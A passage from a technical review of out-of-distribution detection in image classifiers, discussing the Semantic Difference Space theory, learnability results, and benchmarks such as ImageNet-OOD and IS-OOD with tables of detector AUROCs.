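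Choosing the right directions requires OOD examples, and the choice doesn't carry over from one OOD set to another. The 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector considerably worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals.

### Attempts at repair

The obvious remedy is to show the network some outliers during training. In outlier exposure, the network learns the usual task and also learns to be maximally unsure about a second set of images:

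$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\left[\ell(f(x'), u)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $u$ assigns equal probability to every training class, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy also fell by more than ten percent on images of the known classes that were altered or came from a different source.

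Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to put hamsters and mice there. The extra class covered only new objects similar to its examples, and hamsters look more like porcupines than like cups.

Bayesian methods and ensembles try to measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, which is separate from the ambiguity of an image. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty vanishes with unlimited training data, while OOD images still exist. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, their Bayesian detector got worse as the training set grew, and ended up close to an ordinary classifier.

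The objection holds only if more data eventually determines every parameter, which isn't always the case. If a feature has the same value in every training image, no amount of such data can determine its weight, and a Bayesian model should remain uncertain about that weight. The objection is stronger for the dogs and cats, where the relevant feature may not exist.

Larger networks trained on more data help, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, even the largest network had more than 5% error that the linear oracle couldn't remove.

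Density models have the problems described earlier with house numbers, and Li and colleagues give a simple example showing that even a perfect density model needn't be the best detector. The ID data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data from one with mean 2 and the same variance. A detector flags values that have a low density under a Gaussian with mean $\mu$. With the correct value, $\mu = 0$, it flags values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.86. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the model describes the data increasingly badly, but its AUROC rises to 0.92 because the detector flags only the larger values.

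The best score is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density, but the ID data contain no information about the OOD density.

### The directions in which classes differ

Li and colleagues describe many failures without predicting which new classes a classifier will miss. Long and colleagues attempt such a prediction. They begin with a simple case in which each of $k$ training classes is a Gaussian with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i$ and variance 1 in every direction of a $d$-dimensional input space. Their Semantic Difference Space is the set of directions one can build from the differences between class means:

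$$\mathcal{S} = \operatorname{span}\{\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_2,\ \dots,\ \boldsymbol{\mu}_{k-1} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k\}$$

This space has at most $k - 1$ dimensions for $k$ classes, so it has at most two for airplanes, cats and trucks. All the directions at right angles to it form the Covariate Space, $\mathcal{C}$.

Whether a change counts as covariate therefore depends on the labels. The background of a photograph belongs to the Covariate Space for an object classifier but not for a scene classifier.

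The main result is that a fully trained linear classifier ignores the Covariate Space. Take a direction $j$ in $\mathcal{C}$. All the class means agree along it, so the value $x_j$ contains no information about the label. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that connects this direction to class $i$, $p_i$ the probability the classifier gives that class, and $\lambda$ the strength of the usual penalty on large weights. The gradient of the training loss is then

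$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \operatorname{Cov}(p_i(x), x_j) + \lambda W_{ij}$$

If the covariance has the same sign as the weight, each small training step moves the weight towards zero. Long and colleagues assume that the signs match but don't prove it. The assumption is plausible because raising $x_j$ tends to raise $p_i$ when the weight is positive. They also assume that the average probability of every class stays at $1/k$ throughout training.

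Theorem 1 follows. Take any two Gaussian classes with means $\boldsymbol{\mu}_a$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_b$ and variance 1 in every direction, and let $f$ be the trained classifier:

$$\text{if } \operatorname{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_a - \boldsymbol{\mu}_b) = \mathbf{0}, \quad \text{then } \operatorname{KL}\big(f(\mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_a, \mathbf{I}))\,\|\,f(\mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_b, \mathbf{I}))\big) = 0$$

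The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. So if a new class differs from a training class only within the Covariate Space, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both, and any score computed from those outputs has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling the two classes apart. Dogs roughly fit this description if their differences from cats lie mostly outside the directions that separate cats from airplanes and trucks.

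Real networks aren't linear, so Long and colleagues also give a bound that drops the Gaussian classes and the linear classifier. They suppose that the correct output depends on some of the input features and not on others. If the average loss is below $\epsilon$, the trained model's sensitivity to an irrelevant feature $c_j$ satisfies

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}\right| \leq \frac{4\epsilon}{p_m\, P\, \kappa\, (b - a)^2}$$

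The bound covers a region in which $c_j$ runs from $a$ to $b$ and its probability density is at least $p_m$. $P$ is the probability of the region, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. The proof assumes that the features are independent and that the sensitivity is constant across the region. Neither assumption is realistic for images, and Long and colleagues call the result a conceptual extension of the linear case.

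The condition on density also limits what the bound can guarantee. Suppose an irrelevant feature is spread evenly over a range of width $w$ in the training data. If the region covers everything and $P$ and $\kappa$ are both 1, the bound becomes $4\epsilon/w$. With a loss $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the bound is 0.04 when $w$ is 1, but 4 when $w$ is 0.01.

A low loss ensures that a classifier ignores an irrelevant feature only if the feature varied during training. A training invariant describes a feature that hardly varied, and for such a feature the bound is almost useless. The classifier might respond strongly to a change in it or not at all.

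### Keeping the images and changing the labels

Long and colleagues tested the linear theory on four-dimensional artificial data. The four training classes differed in the first two dimensions and had the same mean in the others. Shifting a class by 5.7 standard deviations within the Covariate Space gave MSP an AUROC of 0.505. Shifting it by only 2 standard deviations within the Semantic Difference Space gave 0.784.

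Their image experiments test whether changing the labels changes detection. They used DomainNet, a collection of images of hundreds of kinds of object in six styles, such as paintings, sketches and clip art. They trained one network to name 300 kinds of object and another to name five styles, using the same images for both.

They also varied how fine the labels were, using ImageNet's dog breeds. One network learned 100 breeds as separate classes, while the other learned all 100 as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. Every number in the table is an AUROC for MSP.

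| OOD images | Training labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New objects in familiar styles | Objects | 0.751 |
| New objects in familiar styles | Styles | 0.514 |
| New dog breeds | 100 breeds | 0.740 |
| New dog breeds | "Dog" and 99 other classes | 0.514 |
| New objects that aren't dogs | 100 breeds | 0.952 |
| New objects that aren't dogs | "Dog" and 99 other classes | 0.811 |

The first four rows fit the theory very well. A network that learned styles could barely detect new objects, and one that learned a single dog class could barely detect new breeds. All fifteen detectors that Long and colleagues tried on these breeds scored between 0.500 and 0.530. Holding out other breeds gave similar results.

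The last two rows surprised them, because a network that learned only breeds was better at rejecting things that aren't dogs. Their suggested explanation is that a picture of, say, ice cream contains no breed information and so doesn't fit any breed. Invariants offer another explanation. Every training image for the breed network shows a dog, so a picture of ice cream breaks a regularity that the second network's training set lacks.

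New styles are a harder case for the theory. Long and colleagues left out each of three styles in turn and measured detection and the object classifier's accuracy on familiar objects in the new style.

| New style | Accuracy on familiar objects | AUROC with object labels | AUROC with style labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw (doodles) | 14.5% | 0.804 | 0.948 |
| Infograph | 21.9% | 0.762 | 0.824 |
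| Clipart | 61.7% | 0.530 | 0.845 |

Style labels always helped. But the object classifiers also detected doodles quite well, although style wasn't among their labels and had varied during training. Long and colleagues reply that doodles also differ from the other styles within the Semantic Difference Space, because a classifier that can't recognise a doodled dog is evidently affected by the style. This is plausible, and the accuracies support it, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because nobody could have known from the labels alone that doodles would differ in this way and clip art would not.

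MSP also uses only the classifier's outputs, which omit some of the information in the features. For Clipart with object labels, a nearest-neighbour score on the features reached 0.737, compared with 0.530 for MSP. Theorem 1 is about outputs, so it doesn't rule out this difference.

### Two detectors with opposite blind spots

An invented example shows how the Semantic Difference Space differs from training invariants. Two training classes of equal size have means at $(1,0,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$, with variance 1 in every direction. The means differ only along the first axis, so that axis is the Semantic Difference Space, and the best linear classifier gives the first class a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2x_1})$.

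The invariant account ignores the labels and pools the two classes. The pooled mean is $(0,0,0)$. The variance is 2 along the first axis, because the distance between the classes adds 1, and it remains 1 along the other two. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore

$$s^2 = \frac{x_1^2}{2} + x_2^2 + x_3^2$$

It averages 3 over the training data. Now suppose two new classes appear, one centred at $(1,5,0)$ and the other at $(0,0,0)$.

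| Point | Squared Mahalanobis distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a training class, $(1,0,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Centre of a new class, $(1,5,0)$ | 25.5 | 0.88 |
| Centre of a new class, $(0,0,0)$ | 0 | 0.50 |

The class at $(1,5,0)$ differs from a training class only along the second axis, so the classifier assigns both the same confidence. Its Mahalanobis distance is large enough to flag it, because the training data stay close to zero on that axis. The class at $(0,0,0)$ lies halfway between the training classes, so the classifier gives them equal probability, but its Mahalanobis distance is the smallest possible.

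Even so, MSP doesn't detect the class at the origin very well. That class's images are spread around the origin, and many fall near one training class or the other, so the AUROC is only 0.64. No other score could do better, because the new class overlaps so much with the training classes.

If the training classes were more compact, a curved invariant could detect a new class between them, as it did with the bicycle halfway between dogs and cars. The Semantic Difference Space, however, could detect the class at $(1,5,0)$ only if someone added a label that depends on the second axis.

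Adding the two scores would detect the class at $(1,5,0)$ but not the one at the origin. Li and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with normalised scores. For some networks, the sum did better than either score alone on textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. When a network's features are the same for a new class and an old one, as with the dogs and cats, both scores fail.

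Low-variance directions do not always help detection either. Li and colleagues took the labelled Mahalanobis detector for ImageNet and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The model fit the training features worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. Rippel and colleagues had found the opposite for factory defects, which the Mahalanobis distance detected far better than the plain distance. A scratch probably changes something that is constant across intact parts, while a new kind of object may differ mainly in directions where the known objects already vary.

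### What a detector can learn from training data alone

A better algorithm might overcome these limits. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when any algorithm could succeed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and expanded their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

In this set-up, an algorithm receives labelled samples from the ID distribution and none from the OOD distribution. It must work for a family of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. OOD detection is learnable for that family if, as the sample grows, the algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error at some guaranteed rate for every pair.

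Let $\alpha$ be the share of test images that are OOD. Write $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ for the errors of a decision rule $h$ on ID and OOD images, and $R^\alpha(h)$ for its error on the mixture. When $\alpha$ is unknown, learnability requires

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so the algorithm has to find one rule that is nearly the best for ID images alone, for OOD images alone, and for every mixture of the two.

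The condition fails when ID and OOD images overlap. In the extreme case, where the two distributions are identical, accepting everything gives no error on ID images and rejecting everything gives no error on OOD images, so the right-hand side is zero. But every rule is wrong half the time on an even mixture of the two. Fang and colleagues use this to prove that OOD detection isn't learnable if the family includes every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, except when the available rules are trivial.

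Fang and colleagues prove that even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, detection isn't learnable for typical neural networks if there are infinitely many possible inputs. It can be learnable if the number of inputs is finite and the model can represent nearly every way of dividing them into ID and OOD.

The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about $10^{7398}$ CIFAR-sized images alone. A rule that accepts only images in its training data would eventually satisfy the definition, but it would need an impractically large number of examples.

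Another result from Fang and colleagues, closer to practice, covers the case where there are only finitely many possible ID distributions, such as a few known datasets. Detection is then learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution, a single rule must be nearly the best both on the ID images and on every OOD distribution the family allows. Learnability therefore depends on which OOD distributions someone chooses to allow. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, though they think detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both class and style.

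In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find these results too pessimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of samples needed can vary between pairs of distributions. Even then, having separate distributions isn't enough to make OOD detection learnable, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs.

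But detection is learnable if ID and OOD images are always more than some fixed distance $\tau$ apart. The algorithm accepts only points that couldn't be OOD under any pair of ID and OOD distributions consistent with the training sample. If $\tau$ is known, it accepts every point within $\tau$ of a training example, which makes it a simple nearest-neighbour detector. Detection is also learnable if the two distributions are separate and at least one has a sufficiently smooth density.

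Whether dogs are far from cats depends on the features used to measure the distance. Dogs and cats overlap in the features of the three-class network, but there might well be a gap between them in the features of a network that had learned to tell them apart.

### Undetectable or in-distribution?

Long and colleagues use their theory to decide which tests are fair. ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes include over a hundred dog breeds, so breed features lie within the Semantic Difference Space, and they consider an unseen breed an acceptable test. CIFAR-10 has only one dog class, so breed features lie outside the space, and they consider it inappropriate to test a CIFAR-10 model on an unseen breed.

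Both verdicts are sensible, but they follow more simply from the new-class definition. ImageNet's list of breeds has no correct label for an unseen breed, while CIFAR-10's "dog" label is correct for any breed. The near-chance result for new breeds after training with a single dog class isn't a failure, since accepting them was correct.

When a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks is shown a dog, the detector can't tell the dog from a cat, so by Long and colleagues' criterion it is an unfair test. But none of the available labels is correct, and the answer "cat" misleads the user. The dog is undetectable, or nearly so, but it is still OOD, because being OOD depends on how an image relates to the task, while detectability depends on the network and the score applied to it.

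Treating the two as the same would make an image's status depend on how a network was trained, even when the task stayed the same. Li and colleagues found an example among 54 ImageNet classifiers. Some had trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, before training on the usual 1,000 classes. These were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than other classifiers of similar accuracy. The labels and test images were the same, so it would be strange to say that the extra training made the images OOD.

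The criterion is useful for comparing scoring rules on one fixed network. Images whose features match those of the training images add little to that comparison, because every rule will score about 0.5 on them. But someone deciding whether to deploy the network needs those images in the test to find out that it classifies dogs as cats.

Li and colleagues advise first choosing whether a model should handle shifted images well or flag them. For noisy images or scans from another hospital, they usually prefer a model that still gives the right answer. To detect new classes, they recommend pretraining on many classes. They also recommend adding an "anything else" class if its examples can represent what will turn up later, but they doubt that this is possible for autonomous driving.

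In the long run, Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Someone must then specify which other distributions count and how common they are. Li and colleagues concede this when they call the definition of OOD "ultimately user-defined". A user who wants the three-class network to reject dogs could supply photographs of dogs, or start from features that already separate dogs from cats.

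## New ImageNet classes with image statistics kept similar

According to Long and colleagues' theorem, a fully trained classifier ignores whatever doesn't help it tell its classes apart. Its scores should therefore respond more to a new kind of object than to a new style of picture. Testing this on real photographs requires images that show new classes but otherwise look like the training set.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built such a set for ImageNet, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. They built it because newer detectors beat MSP at finding new classes but not at failure detection (flagging inputs the classifier gets wrong), so it wasn't clear what the newer detectors were detecting. Li and colleagues later used the set as their main test of new classes.

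### Which classes are really new?

The images come from ImageNet-21K, the large collection that contains ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes. The same people gathered both in the same way, so images of a new class from the larger collection should differ little in other ways. ImageNet-21K takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. Most of the work was deciding which of the remaining classes are really new.

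Yang and colleagues removed every class that is above or below a training class in WordNet, because its images could also belong to the training class. "Frozen dessert", for example, isn't one of the 1,000 training classes, but "ice cream" is, and many frozen desserts are ice cream.

WordNet misses some of these relations. For example, it doesn't place cattle, a training class, under "herbivore", although the images under "herbivore" include cattle. To avoid such cases, Yang and colleagues removed everything listed under "organism". The final list still has a few kinds of people, such as nurses and referees, and a lot of fruit and vegetables, but no animals. A good result on ImageNet-OOD is therefore evidence that a method can detect new classes of tools, clothes and cooked dishes, but little evidence that it can detect new species.

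Other classes have separate names but look the same. People can hardly tell a viola from a violin unless they see them side by side, so the labels probably contain mistakes. Nearly every picture of an aqualung, a diver's breathing apparatus, shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a training class.

Only a person looking at the images can catch these. Removing classes by name left 5,074 candidates, and checking each against every training class would have taken over five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared only classes with the same immediate parent in WordNet, such as microwaves and food processors, which left 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and another six removing mislabelled images.

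### A cat shown to a dog-or-vehicle classifier

Another exclusion rule addresses a harder problem. Suppose a classifier with two classes, "dog" and "vehicle", receives an image of a cat. Neither label is correct, so the cat is out-of-distribution (OOD) under the new-class definition. But the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which is equally consistent with its training images. In that case, the cat is just an unfamiliar kind of animal. Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift" and compare it to a dataset in which one subgroup dominates a class because of how people collected the images.

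To solve this, they give each training class the widest meaning that still separates it from the other training classes. They find the WordNet category that two training classes share, and widen each class until it is one level below such a category. If the only training classes are dogs and vehicles, "dog" widens to "animal", so cats can't serve as OOD examples. If cats were a training class too, "dog" could widen only to something like "dogs and their wild relatives", so a bear would count as new.

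This is a sensible way to build a test, because a detector's answer on an ambiguous image is hard to mark as right or wrong. It works less well as a definition. For the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks, the rule widens "cat" to "animal", so a dog no longer counts as new. The test then no longer measures the network's failure to detect dogs, even though "cat" is still the wrong label for them.

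### What the newer detectors gain

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Four of the detectors use the final layer's outputs. Besides MSP, they are Max-Logit, which takes the largest logit, Max-Cosine, which uses the angle between the image's features and each class's weights, and Energy, which combines all the logits $z_k$ into one number:

$$S(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

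Mahalanobis and KNN (nearest neighbours) measure distances between features. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features lie outside the main directions of the training features. ReAct caps unusually large activations before scoring, and ASH-B removes most of the activations.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 13 networks. OpenImage-O is an earlier hand-picked set of new classes from a different source. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and these renditions count as in-distribution (ID) in the last column.

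| Detector | OpenImage-O against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.363 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.350 |
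| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B falls slightly behind MSP, ViM matches it, and the best of the newer detectors, Max-Cosine, leads by only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which ViM and ASH-B disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag images that resemble textures, and ASH-B tended to flag images with writing. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both than ImageNet-OOD.

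Even the small gain on ImageNet-OOD doesn't come from noticing new classes. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, the AUROC splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

$A_{\text{right}}$ compares new classes with familiar images that the classifier labels correctly, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares them with familiar images that it mislabels. Yang and colleagues report an $A_{\text{right}}$ of 0.869 and an $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of 0.547 for MSP, and 0.863 and 0.618 for Max-Logit. Weighting these by the classifier's 76% accuracy gives totals of 0.792 for MSP and 0.804 for Max-Logit. Max-Logit's whole advantage comes from giving more normal scores to familiar images that the classifier mislabels. That is fine if the detector should flag only new classes, but a failure detector should do the opposite.

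### Renditions, an ostrich and untrained networks

All nine AUROCs in the last column are below 0.5, so the detectors usually give a rendition of a familiar class a higher out-of-distribution score than an ordinary photograph of a new class. MSP's AUROC is the closest to 0.5. Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors respond more to covariate shift than to new classes, and that this tendency is stronger in the newer detectors than in MSP.

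An obvious objection is that renditions may simply be further from the training photographs than the new classes are. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured every image's distance to its nearest ImageNet photograph. They used features from a separate network that had trained without labels on PASS, a substitute for ImageNet. They then sorted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each by this distance, computed an AUROC for each subset with a ResNet-50 classifier, and fitted a line to each dataset:

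$$\text{AUROC} = \beta \cdot \text{distance} + \alpha$$

For Energy, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD. The two datasets' intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct but overlapped for MSP. So at a similar distance, the newer detectors identified renditions more easily than new classes.

The strength of this evidence depends on the distance measure. The PASS network learned by matching altered copies of the same photograph, which probably taught it to give less weight to colour and similar changes, so a rendition may differ from ImageNet more than its distance suggests. Comparing $\alpha$ is also a little awkward because it is the predicted AUROC at distance zero, and lines with different slopes can be far apart there but close elsewhere. For Energy and ViM, though, the fitted lines also stayed apart over the plotted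 range.

Many renditions score as strange even when the classifier labels them correctly, so its frequent errors on renditions don't fully explain the effect. At a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP rejects 41.9% of the correctly labeled renditions, and ViM rejects 68.8%.

The ostrich example is a single image, which a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with nearly 100% confidence. MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it as more normal than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the label stayed correct and the confidence fell only to 98%, so MSP still scored the image as more normal than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. That figure dropped to 83.7% with Energy and to about 61% with ViM and ReAct. The example illustrates the finding well, but one chosen photograph can't show how common such drops are.

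Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. They reasoned that a network that has learned nothing has no in-distribution, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. But the detectors scored blurred photographs as more unusual than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and renditions as less unusual. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.5.

Blur changes an image's statistics, and even random features can reflect that change, so I don't think this is quite the failure it appears to be.

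"In-distribution" can still have a meaning for an untrained network, since a detector such as KNN compares each image with the training photographs whatever the network's weights are. On the renditions, the untrained network's results went in the opposite direction from the trained networks' results, so the bias of an untrained network can't explain what the trained networks did. The most useful figure may be the 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that the new classes have much the same simple statistics as ImageNet.

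Whether a detector responds more to covariate shift than to new classes also depends on the type of covariate shift. When the familiar images came from ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other damage to ordinary ImageNet photographs, five of the nine detectors scored the new classes as stranger more often than not. MSP's AUROC was 0.555.

### Why didn't training remove the response to style?

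Long and colleagues' theorem seems to imply the opposite result, namely that a painted dog gets the same outputs as a photographed one.

But that follows only if style lies outside the Semantic Difference Space, which can have up to 999 dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. There are so many classes that colour, texture and outline all help to tell some of them apart. For example, a lemon differs from an orange largely in colour. A pencil sketch removes colour and most texture, so it probably changes the image within the Semantic Difference Space even though the correct label stays the same.

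Real networks also don't meet the theorem's assumptions of a linear classifier and Gaussian classes. The non-linear version needs a low training loss, and it guarantees little about anything that hardly varied in training, such as whether a dog is real or embroidered, since ImageNet has few embroidered dogs.

Low training loss may not be enough. In a fully converged classifier, the features of all images in a class can shrink towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. If that happened for every image of a dog, style would make no difference. But *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) cites earlier evidence that collapse often occurs on training images but not on test images.

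The theorem also doesn't cover scores that use a network's features, such as ViM, KNN and Mahalanobis. This is consistent with part of the table, where MSP responds less to renditions than those three do. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Energy and Max-Logit use only the logits and also score renditions as strange.

The ImageNet-OOD experiments therefore show that actual classifiers respond to style, but they don't refute the theorem. To test the theorem, someone would have to measure, without looking at the detector's scores, how much of the change from photograph to rendition lies within the Semantic Difference Space. Otherwise one could explain away any result afterwards, as with the doodles.

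### Two axes of change

These comparisons treat class and style as things one can vary separately, and Wang and colleagues build their analysis on that idea. They describe an image by its attributes. The semantic attributes, $Y_S$, determine the category label, as the shape of a beak might for a bird. The covariate attributes, $Y_C$, can change freely without affecting the label. There are then two kinds of shift to detect:

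$$p_{\text{test}}(Y_S) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{test}}(Y_C) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_C)$$

A test image can differ from the training data in its semantic attributes, its covariate attributes, or both. This scheme is clear once someone has sorted the attributes into the two groups, but it gives no rule for sorting them. For the dog-or-vehicle classifier, the features that separate cats from dogs are semantic if the first class means "dog" and covariate if it means "animal".

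Wang and colleagues used ImageNet-SSB for the semantic axis and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C for the covariate axis. ImageNet-SSB is another set of new classes from ImageNet-21K, split into an easy and a hard half. With a ResNet-50, switching from MSP to the largest logit raised the AUROC from 0.805 to 0.867 on ImageNet-R and from 0.646 to 0.679 on ImageNet-C, but changed it by at most about a tenth of a point on the new classes. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who used a different set of new classes.

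The same figures give less support to the claim that detectors respond more to covariate shift. MSP detected the easy new classes (0.802) about as well as the renditions and much better than the corrupted photographs. The two kinds of shift have no common unit, so any comparison between them depends on how large each shift is in the test images.

Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about a second set of images, improved detection on CIFAR-10 but worsened it on the ImageNet-scale tests. On CIFAR-10, it raised MSP's average AUROC against other datasets from 0.934 to 0.986. On the ImageNet-scale tests, the largest-logit score's average over both axes was 0.827 without outliers, 0.789 with photographs of places as outliers, and 0.715 with a large general photo collection. Wang and colleagues found that the method works when the outliers resemble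 the OOD test images, as they did for CIFAR-10. Such outliers are hard to find at a larger scale.

They also doubt that a detector should flag every covariate shift, since a good classifier would label many of the shifted images correctly. Their Outlier-Aware Accuracy counts an accepted image as a success if the classifier labels it correctly, and a rejected image as a success if the classifier would have mislabelled it. Suppose a detector accepts 70 of 100 images and the classifier labels 60 of those correctly. If the classifier would have mislabelled 25 of the 30 rejected images, the score is 85%. Averaged over all thresholds, MSP scored 0.661 and the largest logit 0.658, so the largest logit's advantage on renditions disappears under this measure.

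### New by degrees

If shifts vary in size, being OOD may also be a matter of degree. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare deciding whether an image is OOD to deciding how many grains of sand make a heap, since neither has an exact threshold. For example, "African bush elephant" is a different label from "African elephant", but the pictures are hardly new. They propose measuring how far an image has shifted and leaving open whether it is OOD.

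Their benchmark, IS-OOD, relies on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and turns either into a list of numbers. Long and colleagues learned a rotation of these numbers that puts meaning in the first half and style in the second. They trained it on phrases alone. When only the object in a phrase changes, the first half should change more, and when only the style words change, the second half should. The semantic shift of an image $x$ is then its distance in the first half to the nearest ImageNet image:

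$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} d\big(f_{\text{sem}}(x),\, f_{\text{sem}}(x')\big)$$

In practice they used the tenth-nearest image, to reduce noise. They measured covariate shift the same way, using the second half. The split seems to work fairly well, since the first half alone classified 67.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 70.1% for all the numbers together and 7.3% for the second half.

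One study sorted the 11.6 million images of ImageNet-21K into eight levels of class novelty and eight levels of change in image statistics, then tested eight detectors with a ResNet-50. Most detectors gained nearly 40 AUROC points between the lowest and highest levels of class novelty. MSP gained about 5.6 points per level.

Two detectors behaved differently. GradNorm, which uses gradients, gained 1.3 points per level, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the features, gained 0.8. Long and colleagues suspect that both rely on low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture.

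Within ImageNet-21K, a larger covariate shift made most detectors slightly worse, presumably because it obscured the object. But ImageNet-21K has a narrow range of styles, so Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, including extreme ones such as paper cut-outs and stained glass. Several detectors treated the style itself as a sign that these images were OOD. The Mahalanobis detector gained 2.9 points per level of style and 2.7 per level of class.

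Long and colleagues call semantic shift the main influence on detection, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the narrow range of styles in ImageNet-21K, which has few pictures as unusual as the renditions in ImageNet-R. The lowest semantic levels also include images that any sensible reading would count as ID, such as the elephants. A detector should score about 0.5 on those, so part of the steep rise comes from the mix of images at each level.

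A steep rise doesn't mean a detector is good, either. KNN had the steepest rise, at 6.6 points per level, but was the worst of the nine detectors on ImageNet-OOD. Its rise may be steeper partly because the semantic levels are also based on distances to near neighbours.

The grid also shows that it is hard to change only the class. Only 898 images combined the highest semantic level with the lowest covariate level, and none combined the lowest semantic level with the highest covariate level. Unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-21K tend to appear in unfamiliar-looking pictures. ImageNet-OOD draws on the same collection, so its new classes probably bring some covariate shift too. This added shift should make the new classes easier to detect, so it doesn't weaken the finding that detectors respond more strongly to renditions.

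Measuring degrees of novelty leaves the question of definition mostly open. "Sketch" counts as a style in IS-OOD because Long and colleagues put words like it in the list of styles and ImageNet-21K's labels in the list of meanings. Someone also has to set a threshold for how much novelty is too much before a detector can be used.

### Newer networks

All 13 networks in the ImageNet-OOD experiments were convolutional, but many current detectors use CLIP or vision transformers. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine CLIP-based detectors in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. They split ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 new ones, putting closely related classes in different groups, so that Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are new. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.674 to 0.810, compared with above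 0.9 on the usual far-OOD sets.

Noda and colleagues then added renditions, corrupted photographs and newly collected photographs to both the known and the new classes. Every detector lost 3.7 to 7.3 points, and their ranking hardly changed. So training on a huge collection of captioned images doesn't make detection independent of style. But because the style changed in both the known and the new classes, the drop doesn't show that the detectors mistake a new style for a new class.

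*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests that more directly.

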